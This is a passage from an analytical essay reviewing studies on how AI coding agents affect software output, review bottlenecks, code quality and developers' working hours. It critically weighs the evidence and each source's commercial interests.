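The study also covered employment, which matters for productivity because a firm that finishes the same work with fewer engineers has raised its output per engineer. Using LinkedIn profiles, Chen and Stratton estimated that agents had no effect on firms' total employment, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9%. They estimated the effect on the number of engineers from active workers in Jellyfish. That estimate was also about zero, but it was much less precise and ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8%. If firms had cut their engineers by 10% and kept output the same, output per engineer would have risen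 by 11%, and Chen and Stratton might not have detected the cut.

Jellyfish supplied the data and has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a way to measure whether AI is paying off. But it reviewed the manuscript only to check for confidential information, and a result of "no significant change" does not obviously promote AI tools. A bigger limitation is that all the firms are Jellyfish customers, and companies that pay to measure their engineers may not be typical.

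### Surveys and vendors' data

Survey results are more favourable, but they are weaker evidence. The best-known survey comes from DORA, a research programme within Google Cloud, which sells AI coding tools. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on answers from nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025. More than 80% believed AI had made them more productive, but 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced.

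DORA asks survey respondents about the throughput and instability of their software delivery. Throughput combines how often a team deploys, how long a commit takes to reach production and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. Instability combines the share of deployments that need an immediate fix and the share made only because something broke. In 2024, respondents who used AI more reported lower throughput and more instability. In 2025, those who used AI more reported higher throughput, but again more instability.

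The reversal on throughput is encouraging, and it fits with the arrival of better tools. But the associations are small, with all of DORA's estimates for AI falling between −0.05 and 0.20 standard deviations. Throughput is also an imperfect guide to features, because an urgent repair after an outage counts as another deployment, so a team that breaks things more often may also deploy more often. And DORA compares people who use AI more with people who use it less at a single point in time, so the association may arise because teams that already worked well took up AI more enthusiastically.

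DORA interprets its findings to mean that AI amplifies whatever an organisation is already like. Its report describes a pilot of generative AI among developers at Adidas. Teams that could test and release their work independently gained 20% to 30%, measured by commits, pull requests and how quickly they delivered features. Teams whose work depended on the company's central business software saw little or no benefit. This is one company's account of its own pilot, relayed in a foreword by Gene Kim, who was promoting a book on coding with AI. Still, the difference between the two groups is what one would expect if the rest of the process limits how much teams gain from coding faster.

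The analytics vendor DX has a much larger sample. It surveyed 121,000 developers at over 450 companies and found that 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. That figure measures adoption, not how many features those developers shipped.

Two findings from Jellyfish's data appear to conflict. When Jellyfish announced the preliminary Harvard study, it said that pull requests were moving through companies faster and that those written with AI contained 18% more code. In the August paper, Chen and Stratton found that reviews took 49% longer after firms adopted agents. Both could be true, because Jellyfish was describing a broad pattern among its customers at an earlier date, and engineers may choose to use AI on work that is easy to approve. Chen and Stratton's comparison is better evidence of what agents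 do, because it estimates the change across a whole firm after it adopted agents, including on pull requests written without AI. Jellyfish has published research in partnership with OpenAI, which sells Codex.

A more recent survey is consistent with Chen and Stratton's findings. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that half of them said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI, and 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the finding about review capacity.

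### Why the estimates differ

Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised commits by 109%, while Chen and Stratton found a rise of only 20% after firms adopted agents. Much of this gap probably comes from whom they measured. Demirer and colleagues measured people who had started to use a tool themselves. Chen and Stratton measured everyone at a firm that had adopted one, including engineers who never opened it. In an earlier post, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor, so a firm counted as an adopter even if few of its engineers used the tool at first.

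Suppose engineers who use agents produce a third of a firm's commits, and their commits rise by 62%, as they did for the most active developers on GitHub. The firm's total would then rise by about 20%, which is what Chen and Stratton found. Nobody knows whether the real share was a third, but the two estimates can both be right. Chen and Stratton also think their estimates are lower than most because use is uneven within firms.

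The gains from faster coding should reach users more easily in the public projects that Demirer and colleagues studied than in most companies. Someone who runs a small public project can often write, approve and publish a change in an afternoon, while an engineer at a bank may need a colleague's review, a security check and a place in the release schedule. Still, large gains in merged code seem possible in private projects, since Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a 24% rise in merged pull requests at Microsoft.

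One study found more releases and the other found no significant rise in completed work, but a rough calculation suggests that these results are compatible. On GitHub, about a fifth of the gain in commits from interactive agents reached releases. If the same share applied inside companies, a 20% gain in commits would produce a 4% gain in output. Starting from pull requests instead gives about 7%. Both figures are well below the 12% gain that Chen and Stratton can rule out, and effects that small could easily go undetected in their study.

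A rise of 4% to 7% in finished work is therefore a reasonable guess for a firm that adopted agents in 2025. It is uncertain because releases and issues measure different things, and companies may lose more of the gain than public projects do. This estimate is for the average firm, and one where most engineers use agents every day could do considerably better.

None of these studies randomly assigned people or firms to use AI, but the studies by Demirer and colleagues and by Chen and Stratton track the same people or firms before and after adoption. DORA's survey does not, so it should count for less where the results conflict.

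All the estimates are also old by the standards of this technology. DORA collected its answers in mid-2025. Demirer and colleagues measured the output of agent users only until December 2025, so the figures for weeks 21 to 30 come from people who had adopted an agent by about the end of July. Newer models have probably increased the amount of code since then. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits was fairly stable through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Later models are stronger still, as METR found in its pilot with Claude Fable 5.

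It is harder to say whether more of that code now reaches users. Better models might write code that needs fewer corrections, or they might just produce more code for reviewers to check. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton updated their paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026. The new version covers 655 firms. Woodruff had argued that developers now produce code faster than they can read it, and thinks the new version supports this argument.

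## Why does so much of the coding gain disappear before release?

AI speeds up writing code far more than the other work a feature needs, so most of the gain is lost at later stages such as review. Teams probably also lose some of it to fixing AI-written code, though the evidence on that is mixed.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to any job in which one part gets faster:

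total speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes into that part, and s is how many times faster the part becomes.

A PDF export button might need 20 hours of work: four to decide what it should do, six to write the code, three to test it, four to review it and three to release it. Coding is 30% of the total in this hypothetical example, but the share varies a lot between teams. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the button takes 17 hours and the team is 1.18 times as fast. If coding took no time, the button would still take 14 hours and the team would be only 1.43 times as fast.

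The overall speedup depends heavily on p, the share of time spent coding. If someone works alone and spends 60% of her time coding, doubling her coding speed makes her 1.43 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time at all, she would be 2.5 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the other parts take as long as before, which may be too optimistic. If AI halves the coding time for the button but reviewers need six hours instead of four because there is more code to read, the total falls only from 20 hours to 19. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, but they measured elapsed time, which includes waiting.

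Queues can waste even more. For example, one reviewer who can handle 22 pull requests a week can keep up with five developers who each open four. If AI raises the developers' output by half, from 20 pull requests to 30, the reviewer still approves only 22. The 50% gain in coding becomes a 10% gain in approved pull requests, and another eight join the queue every week. Coding even faster won't help the team until somebody else starts reviewing.

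### How the gain shrinks from stage to stage

Demirer and colleagues built a model of this process to explain their GitHub results. Its stages are the six layers they measured, from lines of code to releases. At each stage, people combine the output of the previous stage with some effort of their own. If the output of one stage rises by a factor of A, and the effort at the next stage stays the same, then:

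gain at the next stage = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- A is the increase in what comes in from the previous stage. Autocomplete users changed 228% more lines, so for them A starts at 3.28.
- θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a stage depends on incoming work rather than on effort at that stage. If θ is 0.75, a 1% increase in incoming work raises the stage's output by about 0.75%.
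- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra incoming work can make up for a lack of human effort. If σ is close to zero, the scarcer of the two sets the limit, as with buses and bus drivers. If σ is above one, a big enough pile of code could compensate for having almost nobody to review it.
- ρ (rho) is σ on a different scale, which makes the formula shorter.

Demirer and colleagues chose the values of θ and σ that best reproduced their results for autocomplete, which directly affects only the first stage. They got θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. The first step is then:

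gain in files = [0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ [0.02 + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54

So 3.28 times as many lines leads to 54% more files. Putting 1.54 into the formula as the new A gives 30% more commits, and repeating the calculation three more times gives the increase in releases.

| Stage | Autocomplete, model | Autocomplete, measured | Unlimited code, model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
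| Lines | +228% (starting point) | +228% | No limit | +741% |
| Files | +54% | +51% | +59% | +187% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The fourth column shows what would happen if AI could write unlimited code while people put the same effort into everything else. As A grows, A^(−3) shrinks towards zero, and the formula for the first step approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. After all five steps, unlimited code raises releases by 9.4%. With 3.28 times as many lines, the increase is 9.1%, so according to the model, autocomplete users already had nearly all the extra releases that more code alone could produce.

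Gains from interactive agents exceed that ceiling at every stage. If the model is roughly right, these agents must be doing more than writing code. An agent can also edit several files at once, summarise its changes and point out what a reviewer needs to know. For autonomous agents, the 34% gain in commits is close to the 32% the model predicts from their extra lines of code. But their 72% gain in pull requests, which they open themselves, is far above the predicted 20%.

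How much a tool raises releases therefore depends heavily on which stage of the process it helps. With the same θ and σ, a tool that raised pull requests by 30% would raise releases by 13%, more than unlimited code could. A tool that raised lines of code by 30% would raise releases by less than 5%.

I would not be surprised by a ceiling somewhere, but 9% is a fragile number.

 The authors call the model "highly stylized", and it simplifies in ways that affect the answer.

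The model uses the same θ and σ at every stage, although arranging lines into files has little in common with publishing a release. Demirer and colleagues fitted these two parameters to only five measured gains, some of them noisy. The 95% interval for releases, about 2% to 18%, is wide enough that many other curves would have fit. The interval for pull requests, about 6% to 16%, excludes the model's 19%.

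The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ. With θ still at 0.75, unlimited code would raise releases by 31% if σ were 0.5, and by 125% if σ were 0.75. (At σ = 0.5, the formula for a single stage is the same as Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s.)

The model probably sets the ceiling too low for a well-run team because it assumes that human effort is fixed. A developer who saves ten hours on coding can spend some of them reviewing her colleagues' work, and the model doesn't allow for that. Demirer and colleagues hold effort fixed because they can't derive a simple solution for how developers would divide their time.

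In the model, every loss comes from a shortage of human effort, but there are other possible causes. Some developers use AI for experiments they never meant to publish. The gains also shrink somewhat from stage to stage among people who adopted GitHub Pro or Docker, the non-AI comparison products, so part of the pattern may have nothing to do with AI. The model is better evidence that coding alone can't raise releases much than it is for any particular limit.

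### Code that needs fixing later

Poor code can use up the time that AI saved in writing it. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes slower or riskier.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by comparing 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Most of the adopters were small, with a median of three contributors.

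In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines and made 55% more commits. The gain in commits fell to about 15% in the second month, and after that there was no significant gain in lines or commits. But the code stayed 42% more complex on average. Warnings from static analysis tools, which check code for likely problems without running it, rose by 30% and also stayed up.

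He and colleagues then tested whether the worse code caused the slowdown. Projects where complexity or warnings rose tended to add less code the following month. But they estimated that complexity would have to increase by about three times its original level, or warnings by about five times, to cancel out the whole gain from Cursor. The actual increases were far smaller, so the worse code probably explains only part of the slowdown.

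Another explanation is that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. Projects kept some of their extra speed in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, which fits this explanation. But developers are also more likely to edit those files in months when they are working a lot anyway.

Most of the extra warnings also seem to come from having more code rather than worse code. After He and colleagues accounted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. A larger codebase still takes more work to maintain, but the problem is milder than it looks from the 42% figure.

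Complexity scores are also only an indirect measure of what matters, which is whether the next developer has a harder time. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested that directly with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. New participants then had to extend that code without AI, each working on a randomly assigned version.

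The new participants were slightly faster when they worked on code from AI users, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI-assisted code also scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, a maintainability measure sold by CodeScene, where Borg works, but that difference was significant only when the original developer regularly used AI. In the first phase, developers with AI had taken 31% less time at the median, and working faster did not obviously make their code harder for the next person to work on.

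This is reassuring about careful developers who used the assistants of late 2024, when Borg and colleagues ran the trial. We can't learn much from it about agents, because nobody in the trial used one for the whole task. The trial also covered only one feature in one application, so problems that build up over time had little chance to appear. Borg and colleagues suggest studying two such problems: bloated codebases, and developers who understand their own systems less because they put less thought into writing them.

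In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on code from agents. They traced the lines that people and agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded whether and why a later commit changed or removed each one.

Overall, developers changed agents' code about as often as human code, but the rate of corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals) was 46% higher for agents' code. Agents' changes also introduced more security weaknesses. When agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month, the rate of corrective work, including corrections made by people, tended to be higher the next month.

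Xia and Miller did not assign tasks at random, so agents may have received work that was more likely to need fixing. Their results also varied a lot between projects. They identified agents' commits from signatures such as a line naming Claude as co-author, so unsigned AI code counted as human, which would make AI and human code look more alike than they are.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects, and found a more favourable result. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant.

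The studies may disagree because they followed the code for different lengths of time. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025, only six months after the release of Codex, which opened nearly two thirds of the agent pull requests in their data, so many bugs could have surfaced later. They also found that people used agents mostly for repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are harder to get wrong. Xia and Miller's result is somewhat more convincing because they followed the code for longer, and it is consistent with DORA's finding that heavier users of AI reported less stable releases.

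Even so, extra bugs are unlikely to account for most of the missing gain. Say a team spends 10 of every 100 working days on fixing bugs. It starts using agents for half of its code, and the total amount of code grows by 20%. If agents' code needs 46% more fixing, the team will now spend almost 15 days on bugs:

10 × 1.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.46) ≈ 14.8

Losing five days in a hundred matters, but it's far too little to explain why doubling commits leads to only 20% more releases. The loss could be larger if a few of the bugs take very long to fix, or smaller if agents fix most of them.

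### Is the bottleneck moving?

If the main problem is that AI helps with only one part of the job, that problem should shrink as AI helps with the others. In the 20-hour example, halving the time for coding, testing and review would cut the total to 13.5 hours. The team would be 1.48 times as fast, a little better than if coding took no time and everything else took as long as before.

AI tools can already do some of each. An AI reviewer reads a pull request, comments on possible bugs and may suggest a fix before a person looks at it. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, what counts is how much AI output a person can check in an hour:

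usable output = the smaller of (AI output) and (hours of review × output checked per hour)

If agents open 40 pull requests and a developer has five hours to check them at three an hour, the team can use only 15. It could still use only 15 if the agents opened 80. That number would double to 30 if an AI reviewer let her check six an hour, or if a better coding agent produced work that took half as long to check.

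There seems to be no good study of how much AI reviewers raise that number. It is also unclear how much human review they can safely replace. If the reviewing model tends to miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, its approval adds little.

Awan (2026) studied whether people review code differently once agents join a project. She followed 669 developers across 103 projects and compared them with 228 developers in projects without visible agent activity. After agents joined, developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews changed in the same way in the comparison projects, so Awan attributes the change to a wider shift in how people develop software.

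That wider change could itself involve AI, because developers in the comparison projects may have been using it privately. If so, the comparison would hide some of AI's effect. Faster reviews are an improvement only if they still catch the problems. Xia and Miller found that each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of changes a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code. By that estimate, a project that merged half its changes unreviewed would have about a third more maintenance than one that reviewed everything. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways too, so reviewing more might not remove the whole difference.

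Automated tests reduce the burden on reviewers because they can reject a change that breaks something before anyone reads it. An agent can write a test in a minute, and Awan found small improvements on all three of her measures of testing after agents arrived. But if an agent misunderstands the request and writes both the code and the tests, the tests may pass while the feature does the wrong thing.

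Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) suggests that agents are still far from producing code that needs no correction. For this benchmark, maintainers of open-source projects wrote the criteria for whether they would accept a change. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and the rest receive a weighted score. The best model in the results published in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, though this isn't the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, writes that models still have trouble working out what users want and following unstated constraints.

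In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

| Work at OpenAI, October 2026 | Estimated share finished without human help |
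|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Tasks of two to four hours | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 35% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Progress over those seven months was fast. Agents did best at watching training runs, which is a kind of checking, and worst at inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users and so is closer to a shipped product. These differences don't fit a simple division of labor in which AI writes the code and people check it.

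These are a company's estimates for research work with its own agents, so other companies shouldn't expect the same percentages. Most couldn't match the spending either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of agents a day. Agents can also take on longer work under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI announced a system in September that can do well-defined research tasks this way, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

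Steady improvement in agents could produce a sudden improvement in output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a theory about groups of neighbouring steps. When AI does one step, a person normally checks the result. When AI does several steps in a row, the person can check only the last one, which saves time but raises the chance of an error along the way.

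In a simple version, the task has three steps, each check takes an hour, and the agent repeats any work that fails a check. If each step succeeds with probability q, checking every step takes an average of 3/q hours. Checking only at the end takes an average of 1/q³ hours, because all three steps have to succeed in the same attempt.

| Chance that a step succeeds | Hours, checking every step | Hours, checking only the end |
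|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.4 |

When the AI gets each step right 50% of the time, it is faster for the team to check every step. From about 58%, it is faster to check only the end result, and each further improvement then saves much more time. Going from 50% to 90% cuts checking from 6 hours to 1.4 if the team makes this switch, but only to 3.3 if it keeps checking every step. OpenAI's 46% for tasks of two to four hours would be below the threshold in this example, though the steps in a small feature may be easier, and the threshold depends on how long each check takes.

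The theory also implies that AI helps less when the steps it can do are scattered among steps it can't. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that AI did a smaller share of the steps it could do in occupations where those steps were more scattered. The evidence is indirect, since they used a GPT model to work out the order of steps in each job. But it suggests that a company's own rules could limit its gains. A bank that requires a person to approve the design, the code and the release separately will still pay people for all three checks, however reliable its agents become.

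## Do developers work fewer hours when AI saves them time?

Developers probably don't work fewer hours when AI saves them time. No good study seems to have found that developers worked noticeably fewer hours after they started using AI, and some studies found that they worked slightly more in the evenings. But the change in hours looks small compared with the change in how much developers do in each hour.

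Work intensification means that the same worker takes on more tasks, works faster or works longer hours. A study can find one of these without the others. Suppose AI saves a developer three hours on the PDF export button. She could spend them on a second button, which raises her pace but not her hours. She could draw the page layouts she used to leave to a designer, which widens the scope of her job. If she also checks on an agent after dinner, her hours get longer. Or she could go home early on Friday and work fewer hours.

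### Inside one technology company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, drew wide attention to the problem with a February 2026 article in Harvard Business Review. They had studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed employees two days a week and interviewed about 40 of them. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

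Tech Brew (2026) reports that product managers started writing code with AI and designers used it to take on engineering tasks. Engineers had to review this work, so an engineer could end up with more to do even if she never used AI herself.

Work also spread into breaks and evenings because AI made it easy to start a task. Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that people sent prompts during lunch, before meetings or at night when an idea came to them. They also kept more tasks going at once, and some ran several agents while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

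Employees often enjoyed this at the time, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some told Ye that they felt busier and less able to disconnect. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, quotes one employee who had expected to save time: "You just work the same amount or even more."

Ranganathan and Ye could see work that commit logs don't record, such as a prompt sent over lunch. But they studied one company and had no comparison group, so they can't show that AI caused the extra work. Employees might have been busier in 2025 because of a product launch or fear of layoffs, and a similar company without AI might have changed in the same way. Interviews also can't establish how many hours people added, or whether a prompt sent at lunch replaced work they would otherwise have done later in the day.

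Anthropic also found that its own engineers were doing a wider range of work, including tasks they used to neglect. Some worried about losing deeper technical skills, while others liked thinking at a higher level. Anthropic points out that its engineers have unusually early access to new tools, so they aren't typical either.

### Working hours in larger samples

Two large studies have measured working time directly, and they disagree.

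In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which people record what they did the previous day in 15-minute intervals. They estimated each occupation's exposure to generative AI and compared hours in 2022 with hours in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared. Work hours rose in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure added 3.75 hours of work a week and reduced leisure by 3.85 hours. The average person in the sample worked 35.2 hours a week, so work time increased by more than a tenth.

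They found a smaller effect from 2004 to 2023, using data on more than 124,000 people. For this analysis, they measured exposure by comparing descriptions of each occupation's tasks with AI patents. The same increase in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 more hours when they compared each occupation only with itself over time. People spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling, while their recreational screen time hardly changed.

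Jiang and colleagues compare occupations, so their results don't depend on which individuals chose to use AI. They also control for age, education and family, and for anything that affected a whole state or industry in a given year. But occupations exposed to AI may have changed in 2023 for other reasons. The comparison includes only one year of data before ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it whether hours in those occupations were already rising.

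The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which a third of organisations were using generative AI in 2023. If a third of workers in a highly exposed occupation used it and nobody in a less exposed one did, each user would have had to work about 11 hours longer a week to produce a gap of 3.75 hours. Something other than people's own use of AI probably accounts for much of the gap. The long-run estimate is weak for a different reason. Many of the patents it counts as AI have little to do with today's tools. One of the most influential is a 2002 Microsoft patent on auto-completion.

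Jiang and colleagues also excluded the technology sector, so their study provides little evidence about software companies. Their sample could include a developer at a hospital but probably not one at a firm that sells software.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to find out who used AI. The survey took place in late 2024 and covered 11 occupations, including software development. The researchers then linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's hours and pay.

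The study used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than comparable non-users without such encouragement, but this gap existed before ChatGPT, so it does not show a benefit from AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in recorded hours and can rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week.

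Workers did save time, just not very much. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3%, or a little over an hour a week. If users had taken all of it as time off, their recorded hours would have fallen by more than the data allow. Instead, 85% of users said they moved the time they saved to other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. (People could give more than one answer.)

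Some of those other tasks existed only because of AI. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where their employer promoted AI, and about 8% had where it didn't. Developers mentioned giving coding assistants feedback and examples from their projects as new tasks. Across all 11 occupations, about 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new tasks, mostly related to their students' use of AI.

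Official records measure developers' contracted hours well, but not the work they do at home. If a salaried developer spends an hour working with a coding agent after dinner, her recorded hours probably won't change. They also won't change if she finishes early and spends the afternoon reading the news at her desk, which she may not want to admit in a survey.

Time-use diaries should capture both, so the two studies could each be partly right. The Danish study is more convincing, though, on whether using AI lengthens the working week, because it follows the same people over time and records which of them used AI. An extra 3.75 hours a week would probably show up in its data unless almost all of it was unpaid. But the data end in December 2024, before interactive agents arrived, and they cover chatbots in general rather than coding tools.

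People seem to take more leisure when AI saves them time at home. Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied the browsing histories of more than 200,000 US households, according to UCLA Anderson Review. In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert writes that households spent more time on leisure browsing after they adopted ChatGPT. Browsing at home is very different from developing software, but the finding suggests that the lack of free time at work has more to do with how jobs are set up than with a general reluctance to relax. Unlike someone who finishes booking a holiday early, an employee who finishes a feature early usually still has the rest of her contracted hours to fill.

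### Evenings and weekends

The most widely reported figures for developers come from Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. It followed more than 500 developers in a 15-month project that included surveys and interviews, according to the Tech Waka Podcast's *27% More Productive or Just Working Weekends?* (2026). Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that after companies introduced AI, their engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests, and commits outside their usual hours rose by 19.6%.

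These figures are weaker evidence of longer hours than they appear. Suppose a team makes 100 commits a week, ten of them outside usual hours. If total commits grew as fast as merged pull requests did, the team would now make 127, with 12 outside usual hours, and the share outside usual hours would have fallen from 10% to 9.4%. The team might be working the same evenings as before and committing more often. But if total commits grew by less than 20%, the share would have risen.

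Multitudes' report doesn't establish that AI caused the changes, as Scientific American notes. The report's interviews support the idea that people worked longer. Lauren Peate, the company's founder, says engineers felt under pressure to get more done. Conffab's *What We Learned Taking a Culture-First Approach to AI Adoption at scale* describes a similar rise in out-of-hours commits in a study of about 200 engineers with the software company Culture Amp. Multitudes collected those data too, so they are not independent confirmation.

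The best data on developers' hours come from He and colleagues, who studied the company that aimed to double its merged pull requests. They looked at when developers opened pull requests, committed code and wrote reviews, and counted activity as outside usual hours if it fell more than five hours from the middle of that developer's normal working pattern in 2024.

| Average per developer | January–April 2025 | April 2026 |
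|---|---|---|
| Days with any activity, per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Weekend days with any activity, per month | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Developers worked about one more day a month, but they completed far more each day. According to estimates by He and colleagues, AI had raised active days by 13% and pull requests per active day by 59% at April 2026 levels of use. Extra days therefore explain at most about a fifth of the gain in pull requests.

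The time between a developer's first and last activity of the day also grew, by about 40 minutes. This could happen without any change in her hours. Suppose she works eight hours a day and leaves four timestamps at random moments. On average, the first and last will be 4.8 hours apart. If AI lets her finish a little more and she leaves five timestamps, they will be 5.3 hours apart, and her day will seem half an hour longer. The number of days with activity could also rise without her working more, because someone who commits more often is less likely to have a working day with no recorded activity.

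The share of activity outside usual hours is stronger evidence of extra evening work, because it would have stayed at 7% if developers had doubled their activity equally during the day and evening. It rose by four percentage points, and He and colleagues attribute two to three of those points to AI. The results were similar when they counted only opened pull requests and written reviews, so agents committing code overnight probably don't explain the rise. Developers at this company seem to have done more in the evenings, although some may have taken time off during the day to compensate. They were also working towards an ambitious target, so the pattern may be different elsewhere.

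Public code shows a smaller difference. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of commits with AI-written code were made outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of other commits, and found no consistent difference at weekends. These results suggest that developers don't use AI mainly late at night, but they compare commits rather than people, so they can't show whether anyone worked longer.

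Surveys make the problem look much worse. According to Harness' *The AI Multiplier Effect*, 96% of developers who used AI coding tools very frequently had to work evenings or weekends at least a few times a month, compared with 66% of those who used them occasionally. Much of this gap may have other causes. A team that releases software every day probably has more emergencies than one that releases twice a year, and it may also use AI more. The question covered work that employers required, often because of releases or failures in live software, so it would miss the voluntary evening prompts that Ranganathan and Ye describe. Harness sells tools for testing and releasing software, so it benefits if companies think this part of the process is failing.

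### Drudgery, satisfaction and burnout

Developers say that AI saves them a lot of time, though their estimates differ. In DX's data, the average was 3.9 hours a week in the first quarter of 2026, and 4.7 for people who used AI every day. Workers in general reported saving more, 11 hours, in a survey by Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), published in *The Work AI Index 2026*. The report also calls the hidden work of looking after AI tools "botsitting". Ranganathan co-wrote it, and Glean, which sells AI software for offices, published it.

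The trend is unclear too. DX expects its figure to keep rising, but Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, found a decline in its 2026 survey. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved over that year, so they probably didn't start saving less time on the same tasks. Developers may have become more realistic in their estimates, or they may now subtract the time they spend correcting AI. None of these figures measures time off. A developer who saves four hours on coding and spends them on code review is counted as saving four hours, despite working just as long.

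AI may have changed the kind of tedious work developers do more than the amount. Sonar (2026) surveyed more than 1,100 developers, who still spent about 24% of their week on frustrating or unproductive work. They spent less time on some old chores but now had to correct and rewrite unreliable AI code. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it has a reason to stress this problem.

There is better evidence that AI can reduce tedious work for some people. Frank Nagle and his co-authors found that software developers with access to generative AI did more core coding and fewer non-coding tasks, according to MIT Sloan. Scientific American describes this shift among open-source developers, who spent less time reviewing contributions and maintaining lists of issues. Their work became narrower, the reverse of what Ranganathan and Ye saw. The two findings are compatible, since a programmer who hates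 project management and a product manager who wants to write code may both use AI to do more of what they like. But the project may be worse off if nobody else takes over the reviews.

Many developers also say they are happier with AI. *The SPACE of AI*, which Microsoft published, surveyed over 500 developers and interviewed and observed some of them. Developers reported greater efficiency and satisfaction, especially with routine tasks. Satisfaction can rise even if hours get longer, because people may prefer 42 hours of interesting work to 40 hours of dull work. Octopus Deploy's *2026 AI Pulse Report* also says that AI reduces burnout, but relies on other people's research for this. For satisfaction, it cites a case study in which 60% to 75% of Copilot users felt more fulfilled and less frustrated. That study shouldn't count for much, because it was published by GitHub, which sells Copilot.

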